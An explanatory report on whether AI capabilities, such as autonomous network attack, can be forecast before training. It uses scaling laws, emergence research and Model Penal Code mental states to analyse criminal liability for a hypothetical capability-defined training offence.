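# Whether AI capabilities can be predicted before training, and what that means for criminal liability

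## What is a capability-defined training crime, and why does foresight matter to it?

A capability-defined training crime is an offence that a person commits by training an artificial intelligence (AI) system that turns out to have a forbidden ability, such as the ability to break into computer networks without human help. Unlike someone assembling a bomb, the developer of a large AI model may not know at the start what the finished product will be able to do. The developer acts when training starts, but the ability appears weeks or months later, if at all. Criminal liability generally requires a wrongful act and a guilty state of mind "at the time of the act", according to *Artificial Guilt?*, Just Security's practitioner's guide to criminal liability for generative AI. If the act is starting the training, a prosecutor therefore has to prove what the developer foresaw about an ability that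 did not yet exist. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill now before the US Congress, would create such a crime, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals who recklessly breach certain provisions, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

### What happens in a training run

A model of the kind behind today's chatbots consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn text into a prediction. A training run is the computation that turns random initial weights into the finished ones. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, software feeds the model text in pieces, each a word or part of a word, and at each step the model assigns a probability to every piece that could come next. Loss measures how badly the model predicts. For a single piece, it is the negative natural logarithm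 of the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6, and a probability of one gives zero. The software averages the loss over a batch of text, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average, and goes on to the next batch.

Post-training covers the later stages, which shape and extend the model's skills. Engineers may continue training the model on worked examples of good answers, or give it programming problems and reinforce whatever led to a success. They also train the model to refuse certain requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that improvements in capability increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, although more computing power in initial training still helps. The techniques it describes include giving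 a model more computing power while it generates its output, which can raise a test score without changing the model's weights.

Pre-training teaches a model to predict text, including program code and writing about computer security. Abilities such as attacking networks are by-products of better prediction, and nobody specifies them. Post-training is more deliberate. A developer who trains a model to break into practice systems knows fairly well what ability that training is meant to produce. But training on ordinary programming may also improve a model's hacking, because the two rely on much of the same knowledge.

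Capability means what a model can do when competently prompted and equipped, rather than what it usually does. A model that refuses to attack a network still has the capability if a different prompt brings it out. To measure capability, testers choose a set of checkable tasks, give the model tools such as a command line, set the number of attempts, and count the successes. Each of these choices affects the score, and so does chance. If a model has a 75% chance of succeeding at each of 100 tasks, it will score between about 67 and 83 in 19 out of 20 runs of the test.

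### An invented offence and its parts

In a hypothetical example, it is a crime to train a model that scores 75 or more out of 100 on the official test of autonomous network attack. A government agency runs the test by connecting the model to 100 simulated computer networks, with a fixed set of tools and no human help. The model gets one point for each network it takes over. The score of 75 is the capability line, the level at which the law forbids the model. A real statute would need much more detail.

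Lawyers divide a crime into elements. The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, sorts the outward elements into conduct, attendant circumstances and results. Conduct is what the accused does or, in some cases, fails to do. A circumstance is a fact that must accompany the conduct to make it criminal, and a result is something the conduct causes. If a farmer burns the stubble off his field in a month when the council forbids burning, and the fire spreads to a neighbour's fence, then lighting the fire is the conduct, the closed season is a circumstance, and the burnt fence is a result. The prosecution must usually also prove a mental element (mens rea), which is a particular state of mind towards these outward facts.

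The Code has shaped much of American law, though it is not itself law and Congress has never enacted it for federal crimes. *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022) reviews twenty-five states whose culpability provisions show the Code's influence. Section 2.02 sets out four mental states, listed here from the most blameworthy to the least, and applies them to both existing facts and future results.

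| Mental state | Towards a result | Towards a circumstance |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The accused consciously aims to cause it | The accused is aware that it exists, or believes or hopes so |
| Knowledge | The accused is aware that it is practically certain to follow | The accused is aware that it exists |
| Recklessness | The accused consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it will follow | The accused consciously disregards such a risk that it exists |
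| Negligence | The accused should be aware of such a risk, and is not | The accused should be aware of such a risk, and is not |

The farmer's fire can illustrate all four mental states. He acts with purpose if he lights the fire to burn the fence. He acts with knowledge if he only wants to clear the field but sees that the fence runs through the stubble and is practically certain to burn. He is reckless if he notices a strong wind blowing towards the fence and lights the fire anyway. He is negligent if he never thinks about the wind, though any reasonable person would have checked it. For both recklessness and negligence, the *Model Penal Code* also requires a "gross deviation" from the standard of a law-abiding or reasonable person, so everyday carelessness is not a crime.

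Under strict liability, which the Code calls absolute liability, prosecutors don't have to prove a mental element for at least one part of the offence. For example, a by-law might fine anyone whose fire crossed a boundary, however careful they had been. Legislatures mostly reserve strict liability for minor offences. Under the New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability*, the state's enacted version of these rules, a person can be guilty of a "violation" without any of the four mental states, but murder, felonies and misdemeanours all require one.

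The invented offence names no mental state. Under the *Model Penal Code*, the prosecution would still have to prove purpose, knowledge or recklessness, so liability would not be strict and negligence would not be enough. If the legislature wrote "knowingly trains" instead, "knowingly" would apply to every material element, including the score, unless a contrary purpose plainly appeared. A developer almost certainly knows that it is training a model, so nearly all the difficulty lies in establishing what it knew or suspected about the score.

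Just Security describes predictability as the central question when the state seeks to hold a technology's makers criminally responsible, and compares two cases. In Tempe, Arizona, a car in self-driving mode struck and killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company or its engineers, and charged the distracted backup driver. In California, a jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of second-degree murder after two dogs she kept with her husband killed a neighbour. People had warned her repeatedly, there had been about 30 earlier incidents, and she admitted she was not strong enough to control the dogs. The state's Supreme Court later held that this form of murder requires the defendant to be aware of engaging in conduct that endangers another person's life.

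In both cases someone had died, and the dispute was over who could have foreseen the death. The invented offence needs no victim. A developer who trains a model that scores 80 and locks it away unused has still completed the outward part of the offence. The result to foresee is a test score, and because the model does not exist yet, the developer has no history of 30 incidents to consult. Earlier and smaller models are the nearest substitute.

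### Starting, making or holding

The offence forbids a person to "train" a model that reaches the line, but the word "train" does not specify which moment counts. In a hypothetical example, a company starts pre-training on 1 March with an internal forecast that the finished model will score 55. It begins post-training on 1 June. On 20 June its staff test a checkpoint, a saved copy of the unfinished weights, and it scores 71. Training ends on 10 July, and a week later the model scores 78 on the agency's test.

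If the offence forbids starting the run, the case depends on the company's state of mind on 1 March, when it had only a forecast of 55 and some idea of how wrong such forecasts can be. The June checkpoint result matters only as indirect evidence of what anyone could have expected in March. This reading is attractive because the start is the last point at which the law can be used before any part of the dangerous model exists. But the prosecution then depends entirely on the developer's state of mind when it knows least, and on 2 March nobody, including the company, can say whether a crime has taken place.

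The offence may instead forbid making the model. The score is then a result, and the conduct runs from March to July. Under the *Model Penal Code*, conduct can be "a series of acts and omissions". During a training run, engineers restart the computation after hardware failures, change the mix of data, and decide to begin the next stage. Each decision gives a prosecutor a later point at which to judge what the company foresaw. Anyone who made such a decision after 20 June did so with a score of 71 already available and three weeks of training left.

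A company that let the machines keep running after 20 June would be harder to convict. Under section 2.01 of the *Model Penal Code*, an omission "unaccompanied by action" can create liability only if the law defining the offence expressly says so or the law otherwise imposes a duty to act. A prosecutor could argue that the company's failure to stop was accompanied by action because the company had started the run. That argument is reasonable, but a careful drafter would write in a duty to stop rather than rely on it.

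This second reading has become more useful as models have come to gain more of their skill in post-training, rather than nearly all of it in pre-training. By the time post-training begins, the company already has a model to test, so it can measure some of what it would otherwise have to predict. It still has to judge how much the remaining weeks will add to 71.

A third possibility is that the offence forbids possessing the finished model, as the law forbids possessing an unlicensed weapon. This stretches the word "train", and a legislature that meant this would do better to say "possess". The score is then a circumstance, meaning a fact that already exists. Under the *Model Penal Code*, possession counts as an act if the possessor knowingly obtained the thing, or knew they controlled it for long enough to have been able to give it up. From 17 July the company knows what it has and can delete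 the weights. In the week before, it had a finished model but no official result, and might only have suspected what the model could do. The Code treats awareness of a high probability that an existing fact is true as knowledge of it, unless the accused actually believes that it is not.

Foresight hardly matters on this reading, so it is by far the easiest of the three to prosecute fairly. But it gives up prevention, because the duty begins only once the model exists, and by then someone may have copied or stolen it.

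Of the three, making is probably closest to what people ordinarily mean by training a model that reaches a given score. It is also the least settled, because it gives no single date on which to judge what the developer foresaw.

### Training compute, which the developer chooses

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, raises much less of this difficulty. A developer can calculate it beforehand from either the model's design or the hardware. If a model uses all its weights on every piece of text, pre-training takes roughly six operations per weight per piece, so 500 billion weights and 20 trillion pieces of text require about 6 × 10^25 operations. If 20,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and they average 40% of that speed for 90 days, the total is again about 6 × 10^25. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations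 in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*.

These estimates are incomplete because post-training adds to the total, and a law has to specify whether abandoned runs count towards it. But the developer sets the compute budget, can keep a running count, and can stop at any point. If training a model with more than 10^26 operations were a crime, a company that crossed the line could rarely claim honestly that it was surprised. For this reason, some laws attach duties to a compute threshold (an amount of training compute) instead of to a capability.

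A compute threshold will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, because two models with the same training compute can differ widely in their ability to attack networks, depending on the data and the post-training. But the company in the example would have known on 1 March, to within a modest margin, how many operations it was about to pay for, whereas its forecast of the score was off by 23 points.

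## Why is loss easier to forecast than a particular ability?

Loss is easier to forecast than a particular ability because it averages the error over a vast number of small predictions, while a test of one ability counts complete successes on a limited set of tasks. Lucky and unlucky predictions largely cancel out, so the average falls steadily as models grow. A developer can therefore train a series of small models, fit a curve called a scaling law to their losses, and use it to predict the loss of a model trained with thousands of times more compute. But a legislature that fears attacks on computer networks will set its limit using a test of that ability, and predicting a model's score on the test from its loss is much less reliable than predicting the loss itself.

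### The loss law

The best-known scaling law for loss comes from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and just over 16 billion weights, on between 5 billion and 500 billion pieces of text. They then fitted one formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

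L is the loss at the end of pre-training. N is the number of weights, usually called parameters, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training run. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. For example, many different words can sensibly follow "She went to the". A/N^a is the extra loss from having a limited number of weights, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. A and B set the size of these two penalties, and the exponents a and b determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

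The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. With these values, each doubling of the number of weights cuts the size penalty by about 21%, and each doubling of the text cuts the data penalty by about 18%. If this pattern holds for models larger than those in the experiment, anyone can calculate their loss.

The team tested its conclusions by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion pieces of text. In the formula, the term for model size is 406.4 divided by about 4,870 (70 billion to the power 0.34), or 0.083. The term for training text is 410.7 divided by about 2,520 (1.4 trillion to the power 0.28), or 0.163. Adding both to the constant 1.69 gives a loss of about 1.94. A model with that loss typically gives a probability of about 14% to the piece of text that comes next.

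The constants were somewhat wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered about 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the original paper had rounded the exponent b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical amount of text. They also found that the fitting software had stopped before it reached the best fit, which the original team later confirmed. The corrected values are roughly E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37.

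The table applies both sets of constants to Chinchilla and to a run with 500 billion weights and 20 trillion pieces of text, which takes about 100 times as much training compute.

| Constants | Lowest possible loss (E) | Chinchilla | Run with 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.69 | 1.94 | 1.81 |
| Corrected | 1.82 | 1.97 | 1.89 |

Two curves can agree closely over the range of the data and still separate beyond it. The correction hardly changes the predicted loss for Chinchilla, but for the larger run the gap between the two predictions is more than twice as wide. The original constants also give the larger run a loss below the corrected value of E, the loss of a perfect predictor, which is impossible if the corrected value is right.

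Besiroglu and colleagues also objected to the original paper's claimed precision. The paper gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that describes how fast the best model size grows with compute. They calculated that such a narrow range would require about 600,000 training runs, whereas the original team had probably done fewer than 500. A court that hears evidence of a developer's forecast will need to examine the stated margin of error as well as the forecast itself.

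The paper's main practical advice, to increase weights and text in roughly equal proportion, still held after the correction. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the reason, which is that the best ratio of text to weights barely changes with the compute budget if the two exponents are nearly equal.

Choosing that ratio is easier than forecasting the loss of one particular large run. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula on the harder task. The formula described the original data well when fitted to all of it, but when it was fitted only to smaller runs, its predictions for the larger ones became less accurate as the gap in compute widened. The paper proposes a rival formula, so it is not a neutral source on the older one's failures, but the two sets of constants in the table would lead one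 to expect this result.

Even with a perfect loss forecast, a developer could not predict how well a model would do in a particular subject. DeepMind had earlier trained a model called Gopher with the same compute as Chinchilla but four times as many weights and much less text. The formula with its original constants gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, against 1.94 for Chinchilla. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Hoffmann and colleagues reported 60.0% for Gopher and 67.6% for Chinchilla, so the model with the lower loss had the higher average. But Chinchilla scored 18 points higher than Gopher in conceptual physics and five points lower in college mathematics. It did better in 51 subjects, the same in two and worse in four. Some of this variation is chance, because each subject has a limited number of questions. A developer who knew only the two losses could not have predicted which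 subjects would get worse.

### What OpenAI forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the most prominent early forecasts for a single large model. OpenAI trained small models by the same methods as GPT-4, using at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. It then fitted the formula L(C) = aC^b + c to their losses, where C is training compute, c is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and a and b are fitted constants. OpenAI made its forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and measured the loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. It reported that the curve predicted GPT-4's final loss "with high accuracy".

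That is impressive, but outsiders can't fully check it because the report's graph plots compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, and OpenAI withheld the model's size, training compute and the make-up of its data.

OpenAI also forecast results on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that solve a problem. OpenAI averaged the logarithm of the pass rate across problems, rather than extrapolating the pass rate directly, and found that this average followed an approximate power law in compute. For this forecast, the small models used at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI registered its predictions before training finished, using only information available before training started.

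The method works only for problems that the small models sometimes solve, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. OpenAI therefore restricted the analysis to problems that every model solved at least once in many attempts. It left out the 15 hardest and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The graph in the report shows the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. Forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

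The omitted problems are the ones that matter for an offence defined by capability. A law is likely to forbid abilities that small models hardly show, such as taking over a defended network from start to finish. Testers who run enough attempts can measure and extrapolate a success rate as low as one in a thousand, but OpenAI's method has nothing to extrapolate if the small model never succeeds.

OpenAI also reported a task on which the trend reversed. In Hindsight Neglect, the task is to judge whether someone's bet was a good decision when its outcome is misleading. For example, a person might pay 5 dollars for a 90% chance of winning 100 dollars, and then lose. The bet was still a good one, so a model that judges it by the outcome will answer incorrectly. Among earlier models, the larger ones did worse than the smaller ones, which suggested that GPT-4 would do worse still. It did better,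 and OpenAI acknowledged that certain capabilities "remain hard to predict".

These forecasts were made when most of a model's measured skill came from pre-training. OpenAI found that post-training did not significantly change GPT-4's exam results. Models now gain more of their ability after pre-training, so a forecast of pre-training loss is less useful for predicting what the finished model can do. Forecasters have since developed other ways to predict test scores, but these also have errors.

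### Abilities that small models lack

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph of test scores against training compute, the score stays flat at the level of random guessing and then rises well above it. Someone who saw only the flat part would have no reason to expect the rise.

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, give three examples from work at different companies.

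| Task and model | Smaller models | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three-digit numbers (OpenAI's GPT-3) | Under 1% below 6 billion weights, and 8% at 13 billion | 80% at 175 billion weights |
| MMLU exam (DeepMind's Gopher) | Under 30% below 6 billion weights (guessing gives 25%) | 60% at 280 billion weights |
| Writing programs (a Google model) | 6% at 68 billion weights | 13% at 138 billion weights |

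Not all of these jumps are as sudden as they look. Gopher, which scored 60%, is more than 40 times as large as the models that scored under 30%, and the figures don't show how models of intermediate size would have scored. The program-writing jump is harder to explain this way, because the model only doubled in size, and the previous hundredfold increase had barely changed scores. But the score rose only seven percentage points, to 13%, which is still low.

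Loss is easier to forecast than a particular ability because it is an average over all text, and any one task makes up a tiny part of that text. The loss can therefore fall smoothly even when one ability improves suddenly. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a single day. In a hypothetical example, one piece of text in a million is the answer to a three-digit sum. A model that learns to add might cut its loss on those pieces from 2.3 to 0.1, raising its probability of a right answer from 10% to 90%. Its average loss over all text would fall by only about 0.000002, far too little to notice on a scaling curve.

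Experts have also seen scores stay flat as models grew and suspected an obstacle that more compute later overcame. In the Word in Context test, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Wei and colleagues recount that GPT-3 did no better than guessing even at its largest size, and that its developers suggested its design or its training objective as possible reasons. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general design, with about eight times as much compute, and it did better than guessing.

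The scale at which an ability appears can also vary between models. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA, with 137 billion, scored at about the level of guessing, while a version of PaLM with 62 billion weights did better. They suggest better training data and differences in design as possible reasons. A developer that uses other companies' models to estimate the size at which an ability appears could therefore find that ability in a smaller model of its own.

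### The ten-step calculation

The main challenge to this picture is *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023). It argues that models often improve smoothly and that the jump comes from the researchers' choice of metric, the rule that turns a model's answers into a score. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right, so scores can stay low for years while models steadily improve, then rise suddenly.

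Suppose an answer takes ten steps, every step has to be right, and a mistake in one step doesn't affect the others. The chance of a completely right answer is then the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of steps right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 6.0 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
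| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

The middle column rises evenly with accuracy, while the last column stays close to zero over much of the range and then rises steeply. Going from 0.60 to 0.70 adds about two percentage points to the pass rate, and going from 0.80 to 0.90 adds 24. If each step is a single piece of text, an accuracy of 0.80 corresponds to a loss of 0.22, and 0.95 corresponds to a loss of 0.05. A smooth and fairly modest fall in loss therefore takes the pass rate from 11% to 60%.

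A short test makes the jump look even sharper. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time has a 0.6% chance of getting every step of a question right, so on a test of 100 questions it will score zero more than half the time. A researcher could easily conclude that it can't do the task at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked their explanation by testing GPT-3 and related models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Performance jumped with model size when they scored only completely right answers, but improved smoothly when they counted roughly how many digits were wrong in the same answers. With more test questions, they found that even the small models gave completely right answers more often than chance.

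They then turned to BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests that had supplied many of the claimed cases of sudden jumps in ability. More than 92% of those cases appeared under two metrics. One requires the output to match the target exactly, and the other gives full marks if the model rates the right option highest and none otherwise. LaMDA's outputs were available, and its jumps under the second metric disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

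This is strong evidence that many reported jumps came from the scoring, but it doesn't show that anyone could have forecast them. Wei and colleagues had already looked at the loss on the correct answers for six BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved even in small models whose test scores were flat. They noted that they still couldn't use this to predict the scale at which the scores would rise sharply. A forecaster who sees the loss improving smoothly still has to work out how much improvement is enough.

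The assumption that steps are independent is also false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, although their approximation matched the general shape of the published curves. The approximation may be good enough for arithmetic, but it is doubtful for a computer attack, because an early mistake can ruin every later step and a competent attacker can notice a failed step and try something else.

### Jumps that a smoother metric does not remove

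Several later papers report jumps that remain when the metric changes. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies tasks where performance still changes abruptly under more forgiving metrics. These tasks include modular arithmetic (in which numbers wrap around, as on a clock), questions about the periodic table, translation between French and English, and transcription from the phonetic alphabet.

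The survey also criticises the formula that Schaeffer and his co-authors used to screen BIG-Bench for jumps. It divides the overall rise in score by the size of a typical step between neighbouring models. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get a value of 8.5, which is below the cut-off, although most people would call the last step a jump. This weakens the claim that jumps are rare across BIG-Bench, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic experiments, which compared different metrics on the same answers.

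A follow-up paper by Schaeffer and other colleagues, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), finds that multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast partly because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.30. It chooses correctly if the three wrong options get 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, but wrongly if one of them gets 0.45. A forecaster therefore has to predict how the probabilities of both the right and wrong options will change with scale.

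*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du and colleagues, plots scores against pre-training loss instead of model size. It tests checkpoints saved during training on MMLU and on C-Eval, a comparable exam in Chinese. Scores began to improve once the loss fell below a certain value. This happened with accuracy, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score, so a smoother metric did not remove the turning point. Du and colleagues therefore propose calling an ability emergent if models with a higher pre-training loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it, as *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) records.

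Developers can predict loss better than any other quantity, so someone who knows the loss at which an ability appears can estimate which planned run will reach it. But that threshold can be found only after some model has passed it, so this method is least useful to the company that trains the first model with a dangerous ability. A threshold found at one company is also hard to apply at another, because loss depends on the text used to measure it, and models with different training data are hard to compare by loss.

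Chance during training can also produce surprises. A number called the random seed fixes a run's initial weights and other random choices. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), by Zhao and colleagues, compares addition models trained with different seeds and tests them on numbers longer than those in their training data. The results fell into two clusters instead of spreading around an average. To check whether the scoring method had caused this, the paper also used a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single piece of the answer, and the two clusters remained.

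If large models behave in the same way, an accurate forecast might be a 70% chance of a score near 20 and a 30% chance of a score near 80, rather than "55, give or take 10". The average of many runs would rise smoothly with scale as more of them landed in the upper cluster, even though each run either had the ability or lacked it. Hoffmann's team observed that developers can typically afford to train a model of the largest size only once, so they never see the distribution. Two companies could follow the same recipe with the same care, and only one would get a model with the ability. However, the two clusters appeared in models trained on addition, and a general model may average out some of this luck. Some may remain, since *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* also reports variation between seeds in language models that answer MMLU questions.

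Abrupt changes also occur within single training runs. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracked several continuous measures of a model's output during training, including word length and vocabulary, and found that they shifted at the same time. The models were small, and a sudden change in vocabulary is very different from a sudden ability to attack networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. It cites sharp changes in continuous metrics, in the losses on individual examples and in models' internal representations. It also concludes that researchers don't yet know which changes in behaviour reflect a change in a model's internal mechanism.

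Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adopts the working assumption that general capabilities will not make large, sudden jumps if inputs such as compute and research effort grow gradually. Performance on a single task could still jump. Because the assumption ties progress to inputs rather than time, capabilities could also rise within months if research sped up. If the assumption holds, a developer has grounds to expect its next model to be somewhat better at most things, but can be much less sure how it will score on a particular test.

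Schaeffer and his co-authors have explained a large share of the famous examples of sudden jumps, and a jump measured only with all-or-nothing scoring is not good evidence that the underlying skill appeared suddenly. But such scoring does not explain the loss thresholds or the clustered seeds, and nobody has shown how to rule out similar effects in a large model before training it.

### From a smooth measure to a pass-or-fail line

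A researcher who suspects that a metric is creating a jump can switch to a smoother one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, recommends this as an early check on any claim of emergence. A defendant can't switch metrics, because a criminal threshold is pass or fail. Under the invented offence, a model that scores 74 is lawful and one that scores 75 is not. The same work explains that a score can change smoothly with scale while the share of cases above a fixed threshold changes sharply. A legal threshold would therefore create a jump even if every jump in the research literature were a product of scoring.

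A smooth underlying measure can still help a developer who can measure it early and knows how it maps onto the line. In a hypothetical example, taking over one of the agency's 100 simulated networks requires getting ten steps right in a row, under the simple assumptions of the table above. A company uses its small models to forecast that the finished model will get each step right with a probability of 0.93, plus or minus 0.02. An error of about 2% would be very good for a forecast made before training.

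| Accuracy per step | Networks taken over, on average |
|---|---|
| 0.91 | 39 out of 100 |
| 0.93 | 48 out of 100 |
| 0.95 | 60 out of 100 |

The small error at each step has become a spread of 21 points. A percentage error in step accuracy is multiplied by roughly the number of steps, so the forecast has a larger percentage error for a longer attack. With 20 steps, the same forecast gives a range of 15 to 36 networks, and the upper figure is more than twice the lower.

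Whether this matters depends on where the legislature sets the line. The actual line is 75, and even the top of the company's range is comfortably below it. If the line were 50, the forecast could not have shown which side the model would fall on. The company would have the same problem with the actual line if it had forecast a step accuracy of 0.97, plus or minus 0.02, because the expected score could then be anywhere from 60 to 90. A model needs a step accuracy of about 0.972 to average 75. If the forecast were exactly right and the true figure were 0.97, the model would average 74 but would still score 75 or above by chance in roughly four tests out of ten.

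All this assumes the company has the right formula for turning step accuracy into a score, and it may not. Suppose a model gets 80% of all steps right across the 100 networks. If its mistakes are scattered at random, it takes over about 11 networks. If they all fall in 20 difficult networks, it takes over the other 80 and crosses the line. If it makes exactly two mistakes in every network, it takes over none.

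Retries also change the result. If a model with a step accuracy of 0.80 can detect a failed step and retry it once, with the same chance of success, its effective accuracy rises to 0.96 and it takes over about 66 networks instead of 11, even though its skill at a single step is the same. Post-training might teach a model to check its work and retry, or an engineer might add retries in the software around the model. A forecast based on step accuracy alone would not account for either.

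Early measurement is also a practical problem. Before the large run begins, the company has to build tests that record each step of an attack, even for small models that never complete one. A test that records only whether the whole attack succeeded will show zeros until shortly before the model becomes dangerous.

A legislature could make it easier for a company to know in advance whether it will comply by setting the limit on the smooth measure, for example by forbidding a step accuracy above 0.97. The limit would still be pass or fail, but the company's forecasting error would no longer multiply over ten steps. However, step accuracy by itself is a weak guide to danger, since the same step accuracy can go with very different numbers of captured networks, so the law would track the harm less closely.

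## How accurately can a model's test scores be forecast before training?

A developer can often forecast a model's score on an established test to within a few percentage points if it has already trained smaller models by the same recipe and those models do better than guessing. A recipe is everything about a training run except its size, such as the data, model design, training settings and post-training. Forecasts get much worse when the small models score close to zero, when the planned run is far larger than any earlier one, or when the recipe changes. A company building its most capable model yet may well face all three problems at once.

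### From compute to loss to score

Until 2025 most forecasters worked in two stages. They first fitted a scaling law that predicts loss from training compute, often measuring the loss only on the test's correct answers. They then plotted existing models' scores against their losses and fitted an S-shaped curve, because scores start near chance and flatten out as they approach 100%. To forecast a new model's score, they used the scaling law to predict its loss and the curve to convert that loss into a score. Meta used this method in 2024 to forecast Llama 3's scores on multiple-choice tests (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*).

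Any error in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted score. For a run with 100 times Chinchilla's compute, the original and corrected constants give predicted losses that differ by 0.08. Gopher and Chinchilla differed by about 0.05 in loss and 7.6 points on MMLU, so a gap of 0.08 could change the predicted score by roughly ten points.

The second stage adds its own errors, because a multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* measures how those probabilities change as compute grows, and suggests that forecasters might be able to fit scaling laws for them too, which would mean four predictions instead of one on a test with four options. Tests that require the model to write its own answer avoid this problem, but small models score zero on them more often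 because guesses are rarely right.

### Straight from compute to score

Krajewski's team, at Apple, dropped the middle step and fitted the score directly to training compute:

−ln Q = A/C^α

Q is the share of questions the model answers correctly, C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each test. OpenAI had used a similar formula for GPT-4's programming score. For multiple-choice tests, the team first removed the effect of guessing. Guessing among four options scores 25% on average, so a score of 40% counts as 20%, because it is a fifth of the way from 25% to 100%.

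In a hypothetical example, models trained with 10^21 and 10^22 operations score 20% and 40% on a test that requires written answers. If Q is the score as a fraction, −ln Q is 1.61 for the first model and 0.92 for the second, so using ten times the compute multiplied it by 0.57. Another tenfold increase should reduce it to 0.52, which corresponds to a score of 59%. But suppose the second model's score was low by chance, and it would normally score 42%. The forecast should then have been 63%, so an error of two points in one small model's score caused an error of more than three points in the forecast.

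The Apple team ran 130 training experiments, using models with up to 17 billion weights and up to 350 billion pieces of text, and tested the models on twelve benchmarks. They fitted the formula to runs that used up to 6 × 10^21 operations, then used it to predict the scores of larger models they had left out of the fitting. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 points on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 points on GSM8K (school maths problems).

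In a separate comparison, the direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-stage method. On one science exam, a two-stage curve fitted the small models' scores better than one of the direct curves did, but predicted the large models' scores less accurately. A developer therefore cannot prove to a court that a forecast was good just by showing how closely the curve matches past models.

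These errors are small, but the largest model set aside had only 6.7 times the compute of the largest model used for fitting. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) examined how forecasts worsen as the gap in compute grows. Using Pythia, a public family of models with between 14 million and 12 billion weights, they tried to predict the largest model's GSM8K results from progressively smaller models. Forecasts from compute became reliable only once the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. The error then levelled off at about 10% of −ln Q. This means a forecast between 3.7% and 6.7% for a model that solves 5% of the problems, and between 47% and 54% for one that solves half of them.

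The same team also tried predicting the score from the probability that a model assigns to a correct solution written in advance. The formula's constants stabilized even when the largest model used to fit them had about 100,000 times less compute than the target. However, the forecasts were no more accurate overall, and a developer would still have to predict that probability for a model it had not trained.

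### Why one team finds forecasts reliable and another does not

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) were much more pessimistic in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They took 46 tasks from an earlier study and checked whether each task's score followed a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss. Scores on 18 tasks (39%) closely followed a line. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, changed direction, jumped about, showed no trend, or stayed flat before rising sharply.

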